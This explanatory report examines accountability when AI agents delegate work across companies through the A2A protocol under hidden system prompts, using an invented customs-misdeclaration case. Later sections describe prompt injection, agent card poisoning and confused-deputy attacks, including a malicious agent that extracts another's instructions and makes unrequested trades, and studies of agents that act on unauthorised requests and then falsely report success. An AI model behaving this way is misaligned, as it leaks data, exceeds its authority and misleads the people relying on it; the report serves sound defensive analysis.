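# AI Agents That Take Instructions from Other Organisations' Agents: Hidden Prompts and Accountability

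## Background: agents that work across company lines and cannot read each other's prompts

In cross-company delegation, one company's AI agent hands a task to an agent that another company runs. A manufacturer's purchasing agent might order parts through a supplier's sales agent, or an insurer's agent might request a repair estimate from a garage's agent. Each company gives its own agent written instructions that the other company normally cannot read. If the work goes wrong, somebody has to find out which instruction caused the error and who wrote it, but the text needed to establish this may be held only by a company that does not want to share it.

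### Agents, prompts and delegation

An agent is a language model in software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the outcome back to the model as more text. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and to aids such as a memory. Together they run a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. Reid and colleagues do not call a system an agent unless it runs this loop. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output would pass for planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding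 or intent.

A prompt is the text a model receives as input. The system prompt is in place before any request arrives and holds the standing instructions of the deploying organisation, the company that configures the agent and puts it to work. A customer-service agent's system prompt might set its tone, cap the refunds it can grant and forbid it to discuss competitors. The deploying organisation is often not the only one writing these instructions, since the model's developer, for instance, may add its own. The request comes next, followed by any documents, tool results and messages the agent reads as it works. A hidden prompt, most often the system prompt, is any instruction that steers an agent and that the other party cannot read.

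An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A company that runs its own purchasing agent is both the agent's principal and its deploying organisation, but these roles can belong to different parties when a supplier configures an agent and rents it out.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, together with a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability". The definition also includes clear roles and boundaries, a clear intent, and some means for the parties to trust one another. A company that delegates in this sense gives someone else the power to act and expects them to answer for the result, which is more than a program does when it splits a thousand invoices among ten copies of itself. The definition excludes jobs simple enough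 for an ordinary subroutine, and it sets a standard that most present systems do not meet.

When agent A passes a task to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C, the sequence from the principal to the agent that finally acts is called a delegation chain. Economists have long studied the problems that can arise when a human delegate has their own motives and withholds information. Tomašev and colleagues think that most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda in that sense, but they expect this to change once agents act for many different people, firms and other agents, whose objectives the delegating side does not know. On that view, an agent's hidden agenda can come from a prompt written by another company, not only from the model itself.

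### The Agent2Agent protocol

Agents from different companies need a common format before they can exchange work. The best-known is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced on 9 April 2025. Until then, engineers had to write custom code for every pair of agents they wanted to connect (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). In June 2025, Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open technical projects. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also manages related standards. The protocol's technical steering committee includes representatives of AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, according to the PyTorchKR forum's introduction *A2A 프로토콜* (2026). The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. By November, the stable version was 1.0.1 and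 version 1.1 was a release candidate.

It is harder to say how many companies actually use A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and reports live use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is also using it to connect to phone assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them.

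These figures come from the bodies that promote the standard, and an organisation can support a standard without running anything on it. Other observers found less adoption. Rijo's article reports five users among 22 AI firms. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, examined what companies publish for other agents to find. Most had a single generic entry, served by the host of their documentation, though OpenSea, an online marketplace, was an exception. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and concluded that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare. They had yet to see an organisation use an explicit protocol to link agents across several of its own business functions. Cross-company delegation therefore exists but is at an early stage, and most firms have not had to deal with its failures.

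### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a retailer wants to import a container of garden lanterns, and its agent contacts the agent of a freight broker, a firm that arranges transport on other companies' ships and lorries. In A2A's terms, the retailer's agent is the client and the broker's agent is the remote agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects, which appear in the exchange roughly in this order.

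1. **Agent card.** The retailer's agent fetches a file from a fixed address on the broker's website. This card names the agent and its provider, gives the addresses where it accepts requests, states how a caller must authenticate, and lists the agent's skills with sample requests. The broker writes the card. Ghumare remarks that the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when choosing whom to hire. Since version 1.0 a provider can sign its card cryptographically, which helps to prove who issued it and leaves open whether the description is accurate.

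2. **Message.** The retailer's agent authenticates and sends a message, which is one turn of the conversation and can hold text, files or structured data. Here it might be a request to move 400 cartons of lanterns to Rotterdam by a certain date, with the product sheets attached.

3. **Task.** The broker's agent can reply at once, or it can open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a current state. A task begins as submitted and then counts as working. It pauses if the remote agent needs more information or further credentials, so a missing carton weight would put the task into the state "input required" until the retailer's agent supplied the figure. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Meanwhile the retailer's agent can ask for the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address to which the broker's agent sends them.

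4. **Artifact.** The output of the task is an artifact, in this case a booking confirmation and a copy of the customs papers.

When the task ends, the retailer has the remote agent's card, some messages, a series of task states and a few documents. Tomašev and colleagues, writing a month before version 1.0 of the protocol, pointed out that a client simply accepts a task once the other side marks it completed. The protocol had no standard place to attach proof of how the remote agent did the work.

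### What the protocol leaves out, and why

The A2A protocol deliberately hides how a remote agent gets from a request to a result. In Ghumare's account, a client gets no access to the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. An early public draft of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 0.2.1 from May 2025, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding ideas, and a later copy keeps the same wording. Two agents are meant to work together using only what each has advertised about itself and what passes between them, without sharing their reasoning, their plans or the workings of their tools. The system prompt also stays private, and the agent card in that early version has fields for an icon and a documentation page but none for the agent's instructions. The principle doesn't forbid a company from publishing its agent's prompt, but leaves that decision to the company.

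The designers had commercial and practical reasons for keeping agents opaque to each other. The A2A Protocol's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, connects opacity with security and the protection of intellectual property, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* likewise cites data privacy and proprietary logic. A freight broker's rules for choosing carriers may be most of what it has to sell, and few brokers would connect their agents to a network that revealed those rules to customers and rivals. Tomašev and colleagues accept this point, and their list of threats to a working agent includes a client that sends it a series of queries designed to extract its system prompt. Opacity also keeps the standard simple, because a client that never sees another agent's internals does not have to be rewritten when that agent is rebuilt.

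The best reason for worry also comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who argue that an agent cannot tell incompetence from malice when it cannot see how another agent carried out a task. A late shipment or a wrong form looks the same whether the other agent made a mistake or followed an instruction to favour its owner.

A company rarely sees the code behind any outside software it pays for, but an outside agent also makes choices that a tool would leave to the company's own agent. Agents commonly reach tools and data through another standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the broker offered a tool, it might be a function that takes a weight and a route and returns a price, and the retailer's agent would then decide what to do with the price. If the broker offers an agent instead, the retailer's agent gives it a goal. A model following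 the broker's instructions then chooses the carrier, route and paperwork, and it can ask questions back or pass part of the job to a third company. A company can put an agent behind an MCP connection too, so the distinction depends on whether the other side exercises judgement under instructions that the caller cannot read.

### The misdeclared lanterns

The broker in this invented case has given its agent a long system prompt. Most of it covers routine matters such as document formats and office hours, but two instructions affect other people. The broker tells the agent to favour carriers that pay the broker a commission, and to choose the customs code with the lowest duty whenever more than one could apply. (A customs code is the number under which an importer declares goods, and it determines the rate of duty.) Nobody outside the broker's company can read either instruction.

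The lanterns could be classified as lamps or ornaments, and the product sheets do not make clear which. The broker's agent books a carrier that pays commission. It then chooses the code for ornaments, which in this case carries the lower duty, and opens a second A2A task asking a customs firm's agent to file a declaration under that code, which the agent does. Some weeks later an inspector opens the container and finds electric lamps, and the customs authority issues a fine for a false declaration.

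Neither line orders anyone to lie. The second is close to what an importer with a real choice between two codes would want. Much depends on how the model interpreted "ambiguous" when it processed the product sheets, so that even a full copy of the prompt would leave part of the story open. But without the prompt an investigator would not know that there was a rule to interpret, and access to the evidence is very uneven:

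| Party | Can read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its own agent's prompt; its exchange with the broker's agent | The other two prompts; the broker's exchange with the customs firm |
| Broker | Its own agent's prompt; both exchanges | The prompts of the retailer's and the customs firm's agents |
| Customs firm | Its own agent's prompt; its exchange with the broker's agent | The other two prompts; the retailer's request, unless the broker forwarded it |

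The broker's agent has a different role in each exchange, so its hidden prompt keeps information from a different party in each. When it deals with the retailer, the broker's agent is the one carrying out instructions. The retailer asks for a shipment and gets one, with a confirmation that shows the carrier and the price. The confirmation would look the same whether the agent picked the carrier for its commission or for speed, so the retailer could overpay for years with no reason to suspect it.

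When the broker's agent instructs the customs firm's agent, the hidden prompt belongs to the agent giving the instructions, so this time the party doing the work is uninformed. The customs firm's agent receives a code and a request to file. The code might have come from the retailer's product database, a tariff specialist, or a standing preference for low duty, and the message need not include its source. A customs firm that knew about the preference would have had good reason to check the goods before filing. The retailer cannot see this second exchange and may not know that the customs firm was involved, since, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, a company in the middle of a chain may prefer not to reveal its supplier to its client.

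They propose that liability in such chains should follow the contracts. If C's work harms A, then A claims against B, and B claims against C; B cannot escape liability by blaming C. This helps the retailer, which can at least complain to the broker. But in their example, the failure starts at the far end of the chain. In the lantern case, it may have started in the middle, with the broker, and led to a faulty declaration that the customs firm filed much as the broker's agent had asked. The customs firm then needs a defence against the broker, its own client, and the evidence for that defence is in the broker's prompt.

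The fine may also have had more than one cause. Perhaps the customs firm had told its agent to accept codes from trade clients without questioning them, or the retailer had told its own agent to press for the lowest total cost. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes in systems of several agents have no single point of failure. The fine could be one of these, caused by two or three private instructions that were each harmless alone. The record of the exchanges would not reveal such a combination. Even within one company, the ordinary record has proved incomplete. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon report that A2A carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about sources for someone else to check an answer.

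Responsibility for the fine could fall on the retailer that wanted the lanterns, the broker that wrote the two lines, or the customs firm that filed the declaration. Whoever decides would need to know where the code came from and whether the line about low duty was in the broker's prompt on the day the broker's agent chose the code. They would also need to know what the customs firm's agent had been told about the goods and how much discretion the retailer had given the broker.

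## Who writes an agent's hidden instructions, and why they are kept secret

The broker's two troublesome lines were only part of what influenced its agent's choice of customs code. Training had already shaped the model, and the agent's software then gave it one long text drawn from several sources. People at four or five companies may have written parts of that text, and some of them had probably never heard of the broker. The table lists these layers of influence roughly from longest-lasting to shortest-lived.

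| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and published rules of conduct | The model's developer | The developer, by retraining or replacing the model | Anyone can read the rules; nobody can simply read what the model learned from them |
| Platform instructions | The company that serves the model, often its developer | That company, at any time | Often only that company |
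| Agent supplier's template | The firm that sells or rents out the agent | The supplier, often in a routine update | The supplier; the deploying organisation only if the supplier agrees |
| System prompt | The deploying organisation | Its staff or contractors | The deploying organisation and any firm that hosts the agent for it |
| User's request | The person or agent asking for the work | The same | The user and the deploying organisation |
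| Stored memory | The agent's software, from earlier work | The software, the deploying organisation and sometimes the user | The deploying organisation; users may see part of it |
| Retrieved documents and tool descriptions | Whoever wrote the document or runs the tool | The same, without telling the agent's owner | Anyone with access to the source |
| Messages from other agents | The counterparty agent, under its own hidden prompt | The counterparty | Both sides can read the message; only the counterparty can read the prompt behind it |

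OpenAI publishes the conduct it wants from its models in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for its model, Claude, in its constitution. During training, Claude criticises and revises its own answers using the constitution's principles (Fortune, 2026). This training shapes the model's tendencies, so an investigator cannot later trace a particular act to a sentence in a file. The rules are also more an aim than a description of how the models behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

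Instructions from the platform provider are easy to overlook, partly because the terms are confusing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reserves "system" messages for OpenAI and uses "developer" message for the deploying organisation's standing instructions, which most of the industry calls the system prompt. OpenAI can insert system messages, and it warns that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of these. A company can therefore write its agent's entire developer message and still not know all the instructions the agent received.

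Outsiders often write the instructions further down the table. Tool owners, for example, write the short descriptions that help an agent choose its tools. Wes (2026) points out in *The dangerous part of the AI tool is who gets to edit* that such a description can affect which records a model selects and where it sends them, and that the owner can rewrite it after a customer has approved the tool. An agent's memory can also act as an instruction, though often nobody wrote it as one. If the broker's agent stored a note in March that the retailer did not mind slow ships, it may still be booking slow ships in June.

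The model relies largely on labels to tell these layers apart. In OpenAI's format, the label is a role, such as developer, user or tool, which the application assigns to every message from outside the model. Whoever builds the agent therefore decides which label an incoming message gets, and the model developers' rules for ranking messages depend on that label.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the sources

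The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the full order of authority. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, rank first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Below these are guidelines, which are defaults that even a hint from context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. A higher-ranked instruction overrides a lower one, and between instructions of equal rank the later one takes precedence. In one of the Spec's examples, a shop tells its agent to steer customers towards the shop's own products. If a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, the model is supposed to decline and offer to describe the shop's.

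OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The division of labour is also the same. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises it as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the work.

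The larger change, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that the company wants its models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and grasp what people intend. But the new Spec also warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces. This is sensible guidance for an assistant, but the more a model fills in from context, the less an investigator can explain its behaviour from a copy of the prompt.

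Anthropic ranks people and organisations, whereas OpenAI ranks messages. In the chapter *Understanding Principals*, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, with "the highest level of authority", then operators and users. An operator is a company that builds on Anthropic's models, so the term roughly matches "deploying organisation". Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give one. The ranking is not strict, because users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove.

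Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's document as an account of character and virtue. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The broker's line about low duty is a difficult case, so the Spec's rules may not help predict how an agent would respond to it.

### What a deploying organisation may not order

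Both developers limit what a customer can instruct an agent to do. OpenAI's root rules forbid helping with catastrophic harm or breaking the law, and the October 2026 revision puts more emphasis on legal violations and on exposing private information. These rules would cover an explicit order to file false customs declarations, but they don't cover the broker's instruction, which only expresses a preference among codes that might apply.

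OpenAI's rules would probably also allow the preference for carriers that pay commission. They forbid its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers, but an instruction to favour the developer's own revenue is an ordinary business instruction. OpenAI justifies this leniency by trusting that developers who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That argument works only when users notice the restriction, and the retailer has no way to notice this one.

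OpenAI thinks people should be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and commits to this in products such as ChatGPT. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it, and these companies write most of the prompts that matter when one company's agent delegates work to another's.

Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to restrict what Claude does for users and to give it a persona, but not to turn Claude against the users it is serving. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It may keep a system prompt confidential, but it should not deny having one. If the broker's agent ran on Claude, the retailer could ask whether it had confidential instructions and should get a truthful answer. That answer would confirm that a prompt existed, which the retailer had presumably guessed, but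 would not reveal the commission.

These protections also depend on which model the other side uses, and A2A keeps that hidden. Anthropic has some specialised models that "don't fully fit this constitution", according to its *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

### The standing of another company's agent

Both developers' written policies deny an outside agent the right to give orders. OpenAI treats instructions inside tool outputs, attached files and quoted text as "information rather than instructions to follow". The revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. These policies do not guarantee that agents will resist such manipulation in practice.

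There are two large exceptions. First, an instruction with authority can pass some of it on to other instructions. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature implicitly wants it to obey the project's instruction files. The customs firm's agent exists to file what trade clients request, so its system prompt will almost certainly give some authority to the broker's agent. Second, a message's authority depends on the role that engineers assign to it. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If the customs firm's engineers put incoming A2A messages in that role, the broker's agent gets a user's authority without anyone having decided that it should. The same messages would have no authority by default if the engineers presented them as tool outputs.

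Anthropic's rule depends on an agent's role in the conversation. Principals can be AI agents as well as people, and an agent that Claude is working for can count as a user. An agent on the other side of a negotiation does not, and Claude should treat its instructions as information, be courteous to it while it behaves well, and become suspicious if it doesn't. The retailer's agent looks like a user when it asks the broker's agent to arrange a shipment, and a user is protected against deception that harms its interests. Within an hour it might start to haggle over the broker's fee and look like an opponent, but nothing in an A2A message marks that change.

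OpenAI also requires a model that delegates work to ensure that sub-agents and third parties stay within the scope the user agreed to and stop when told to. The October 2026 revision adds that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating. These are good rules for the broker's agent, but it cannot check that the customs firm's agent follows them.

### When somebody changes the prompt

The best-documented changes to a hidden prompt happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February, users who got Grok to display its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking for approval.

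On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. According to xAI, someone, whom the company did not name, had bypassed its review process early that morning and changed the prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the change because it affected replies that had nothing to do with South Africa. An instruction that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

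xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. This time outsiders could consult the published prompt, and they soon found a recent line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted it. Four days later, though, the company blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, live for 16 hours, and quoted different instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. So publication gave outsiders a suspect quickly, and it did not prevent the failure or settle which text had caused it.

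In the same month, a newer version, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Many people suspected a hidden instruction. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the behaviour and found nothing in the prompt that told the model to do this. xAI later explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had searched for its maker's views. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this. OpenAI had made a similar repair that April, after an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users. The fault came from training, and OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap before it restored an older model. According to Lawfare, the episode indicates how quickly prompts can change.

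A smaller case affected businesses that build on OpenAI's models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, is titled "OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations". The complaint was that the date disrupted the tests developers use to measure their own products, so even text as harmless as a date, when added by the platform, can change results for a company that did not write it.

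### Which prompts are public

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. Lawfare says other laboratories keep theirs "behind company walls", though xAI has been an exception since the Grok affair of May 2025. OpenAI mainly publishes rules. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide for staff at the University of California, San Francisco, names the Model Spec as the main document OpenAI has released about its system instructions. According to Constantin, Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

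For cross-company work, what Anthropic's published prompts omit matters more than what they contain. They cover Anthropic's own apps and do not apply when another company builds an agent on Claude. They have also left out the instructions that accompany tools, which can be long and can strongly affect what an agent does. The constitution states that Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice, cybersecurity and tool integrations, but it does not give their contents. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, but outsiders still cannot read those messages.

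Published rules also change. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again ten weeks later. It keeps dated versions online, but a model follows the version OpenAI trained it on, so an investigator has to match the model to the right text. Anthropic also expects to revise the constitution. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to commit to at least consulting Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to announcing publicly if it overrides them.

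All these publications come from developers. The broker's two lines would appear in none of them.

### Reasons for secrecy

The broker could defend its silence by arguing that its rules for choosing carriers are a trade secret, and in the everyday sense they may be, whatever a court would decide. But much of a typical prompt has little commercial value. Lawfare found the developers' prompts "dry, fairly straightforward", and its example, from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, is an instruction to leave out bullet points and bold type when a user asks for plain text. Anthropic has published such material for two years and remains a leading developer. Anthropic sells a model, though, not its rules, so the broker has a better case for blacking out the carrier list. It has hardly any case for hiding the line about customs codes, which any competitor could easily have thought of.

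Security only partly justifies keeping an agent's instructions secret. If customers learn that an agent can refund up to £200 without approval, some will ask for exactly £200, and a fraudster who knows which signs trigger a check will avoid them. But people have repeatedly extracted system prompts from deployed models, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The refund limit belongs in the payment software, where it holds even if everybody knows it. There is a stronger case for keeping fraud signals secret, but they are usually a small part of the prompt.

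The strongest reason for keeping a prompt secret is to protect a bargaining position. A buyer's agent cannot show the seller a prompt that contains the highest price it may pay, just as a human buyer could not reveal that limit. The need for secrecy declines once the parties have signed, although it lasts longer between firms that bargain every month. This reason also justifies less secrecy than a company might claim. The retailer had hired the broker to arrange transport and was not negotiating with it over carriers, so the commission was a conflict of interest rather than part of a negotiating position.

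Prompts can also contain personal data, such as an employee's name or the details of a customer's complaint. This is a serious objection to handing over an agent's memory or the documents it retrieved. Standing instructions seldom need such details, and a company can remove any that appear from a copy.

OpenAI is unusually frank about why it withholds a related kind of text, the reasoning that some of its models produce before they answer. It does so partly because the text may contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, and partly "for competitive reasons". Companies are less likely to admit that they are hiding an instruction because the other side would object to it. The commission line is such an instruction, but a company can give any of the more respectable reasons for hiding it, because outsiders who cannot read the prompt cannot tell which reason applies. Most of these reasons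 justify withholding a prompt from customers and rivals much more than from an accident investigator who has to keep it confidential.

### Instructions the deploying organisation has never read

So far the broker has known its own prompt, but many companies will buy or rent an agent instead of building one, and they may not know all of its prompt. The supplier's template sits above whatever the customer adds. The supplier has the same reasons for secrecy as anyone else, but its commercial reason is stronger because the template may be most of its product.

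In July 2025, an outsider inserted a prompt into the public code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon sent it to customers in a regular release. The prompt was an instruction to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept it from running, and replaced the release. The customers who accepted the update had not written the prompt, and most had no reason to look at it.

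Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent and has access to the whole system. A company that runs only rented agents on its own premises might place itself in this tier, but it cannot rewrite the supplier's part of the agents' instructions and perhaps cannot even read it.

Suppose the customs firm in the lantern case rented its agent, and the supplier's template instructs the agent to accept codes from registered trade clients without question. After the fine, the retailer's lawyers ask the customs firm for its prompt. In good faith, the firm hands over the two pages its staff wrote, which don't include the line about accepting codes. The supplier has the page with that line. It has two hundred other customers who use the same template, and it has never dealt with the retailer or the broker.

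## How an agent comes to act on another organisation's instructions

When the broker's agent sends its filing request, the customs firm's software adds the message to the same stream of text that holds the firm's own instructions. Labels showing the source of each part affect how much weight the model gives it, but nothing outside the model enforces them. A language model lacks the barrier between data and instructions that lets a well-written conventional program store a customer's name with no risk of running it as a command.

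The broker's agent could state that the lanterns are ornaments, request a declaration that they are ornaments, or order the customs firm's agent to declare them as ornaments without further checks. All three messages can put the same code on the form. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) expresses this formally. A message *m* in a context *C* has an instruction component, *I(m, C)*, which is the behaviour it calls for, and a data component, *D(m, C)*, which is content the model processes without acting on it. Both depend on *C*, so nobody can classify a message from its text alone. In the paper's example, the instruction component of an email changes with the context even though the wording stays the same.

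In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how an instruction's position, role and source label affect whether a model follows it over a conflicting one. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied only these three things, across 14 open-weight models and nearly 1.9 million scored replies. Models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the cases where they took an action. In tasks that used tools or wrote files, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the privileged system role than when it was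 a labelled user message in the same position. These models are smaller than the best commercial ones, which may do better. But at most 3% of replies mentioned or hedged the conflict, so someone reading the output later would rarely learn that there had been one.

Developers also teach models only a coarse ranking. Models learn fewer than five levels of authority, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), while agents read from many more kinds of source. The customs firm might want to rank its own staff above the template's supplier, the supplier above the broker, and the broker above whoever wrote the product sheets. It would have to explain most of that order in prose, and the model might not apply it.

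### Within the task, beyond it, and planted

An incoming instruction can be legitimate and within an agreed task, such as the broker's request to file a declaration for the lanterns. It can exceed the sender's authority, as when the broker's agent asks the customs firm's agent to charge the duty to the retailer's account, which only the retailer can permit. Or it can be a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a product sheet could contain a hidden line addressed to any agent that opens the file.

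The boundary between legitimate and excessive instructions can shift during a job. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source allowed to direct a task is not necessarily allowed to amend, suspend or revoke it. The broker can order a filing but may have no right to withdraw it once the retailer has paid.

Security research has concentrated on injection, but overreach may be the bigger problem. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added hazards, one at a time and together, to 618 tasks from a simulated set of nine apps. In one task, a user has chosen a new password, and a real acquaintance with no right to decide emails to say that the agent should use a different one. Averaged over 16 models, agents followed such requests in 46.2% of the runs where the message reached them, and injected text in 19.5%.

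Even strong models did worse when hazards were present. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of the tasks with no hazard, 93.7% with injected text, and 45.6% with a request from someone who lacked authority. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 90.8% to 66.7% with the same kind of request. In about half of the runs where an agent read such a request, it acted on it and then told the user that the task had succeeded. The exact rates depend on how the researchers built the hazards, and all the senders were simulated people. Lia and Dipta left the study of requests from other AI agents for later work.

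The broker's customs code fits none of the suspicious categories, because a trade client is entitled to supply a code and the customs firm's agent was supposed to use it. Even a perfect detector of injection and overreach would therefore have let the message through.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone else induces to use its permissions for their own ends. The customs firm's agent is at risk of becoming one because it can submit declarations to the customs authority under the firm's name, which the broker's agent cannot do. If the broker's agent gets it to submit a false declaration, the broker has in effect used the firm's licence without stealing a password or breaking into anything, and the authority's system receives what appears to be a valid filing from a known firm.

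*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) locates this risk at the boundary between an agent and its tools, because a tool may do more than its description suggests. In the lantern case, however, the filing tool did exactly what it was built to do, and the confusion was about whose purpose it served.

Two demonstrations on A2A produced confused deputies. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant that consulted a malicious agent for market news. In one test, the assistant disclosed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary. Here the hired agent gave orders to its client, so a company can be exposed when it delegates work as well as when it accepts it.

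In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, the text of a remote agent's card caused a simulated hotel-booking system to send a customer's personal and payment details to an outsider. The booking then went ahead as usual.

Both companies sell products for securing or testing such systems. They showed that their attacks can work, but neither reported how often its attack failed. Unit 42 said it had found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen its attack in real use.

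### Attempts and compliance on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents with different owners read each other's posts in public. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Riegler and Gautam of the Norwegian laboratory Simula examined 19,802 posts from 72 hours at the end of that January. They found 506 posts (2.6%) with embedded instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read them. A single account had written 60 of these, nearly all duplicates. The researchers counted attempts and did not measure how many agents obeyed.

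The count also depends on the definition. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) looked for any language that might prompt another agent to act, and found it in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Most of these posts may not have been hostile, since agents on the site often swapped tips. A filter that blocked them all would have removed almost a fifth of the posts studied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the injection risk structural, because one bot's output is another's input.

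Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs published posts with links to a site they controlled, and within a week more than 1,000 distinct agent addresses had visited it, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*. In the laboratory, agents built on GPT-5.2 and two Claude models largely ignored crude injections but engaged with posts written as ordinary stories. Opening a link is a minor action that many owners would want their agents to take, so the result is better evidence that outsiders can steer large numbers of agents than that they can make agents do serious harm.

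### Whether agents obey other agents more readily than people

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested carried out a harmful request when a peer agent made it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reported that injections passed from agent to agent succeeded 31% of the time in a test system with six agents. Filters on the system's inputs do not check these messages, because they travel between agents inside the system.

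Neither figure isolates the effect of the sender. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*. They wrote 30 harmful tasks in the language of routine office work and had one agent, the planner, turn each into steps for a second agent to execute. The second agent received the steps either as an ordinary user message or with a system prompt stating that the planner had "validated and approved" them. Another model judged how often the second agent complied.

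| Executing model | Steps in an ordinary user message | Steps described as approved by the planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% |

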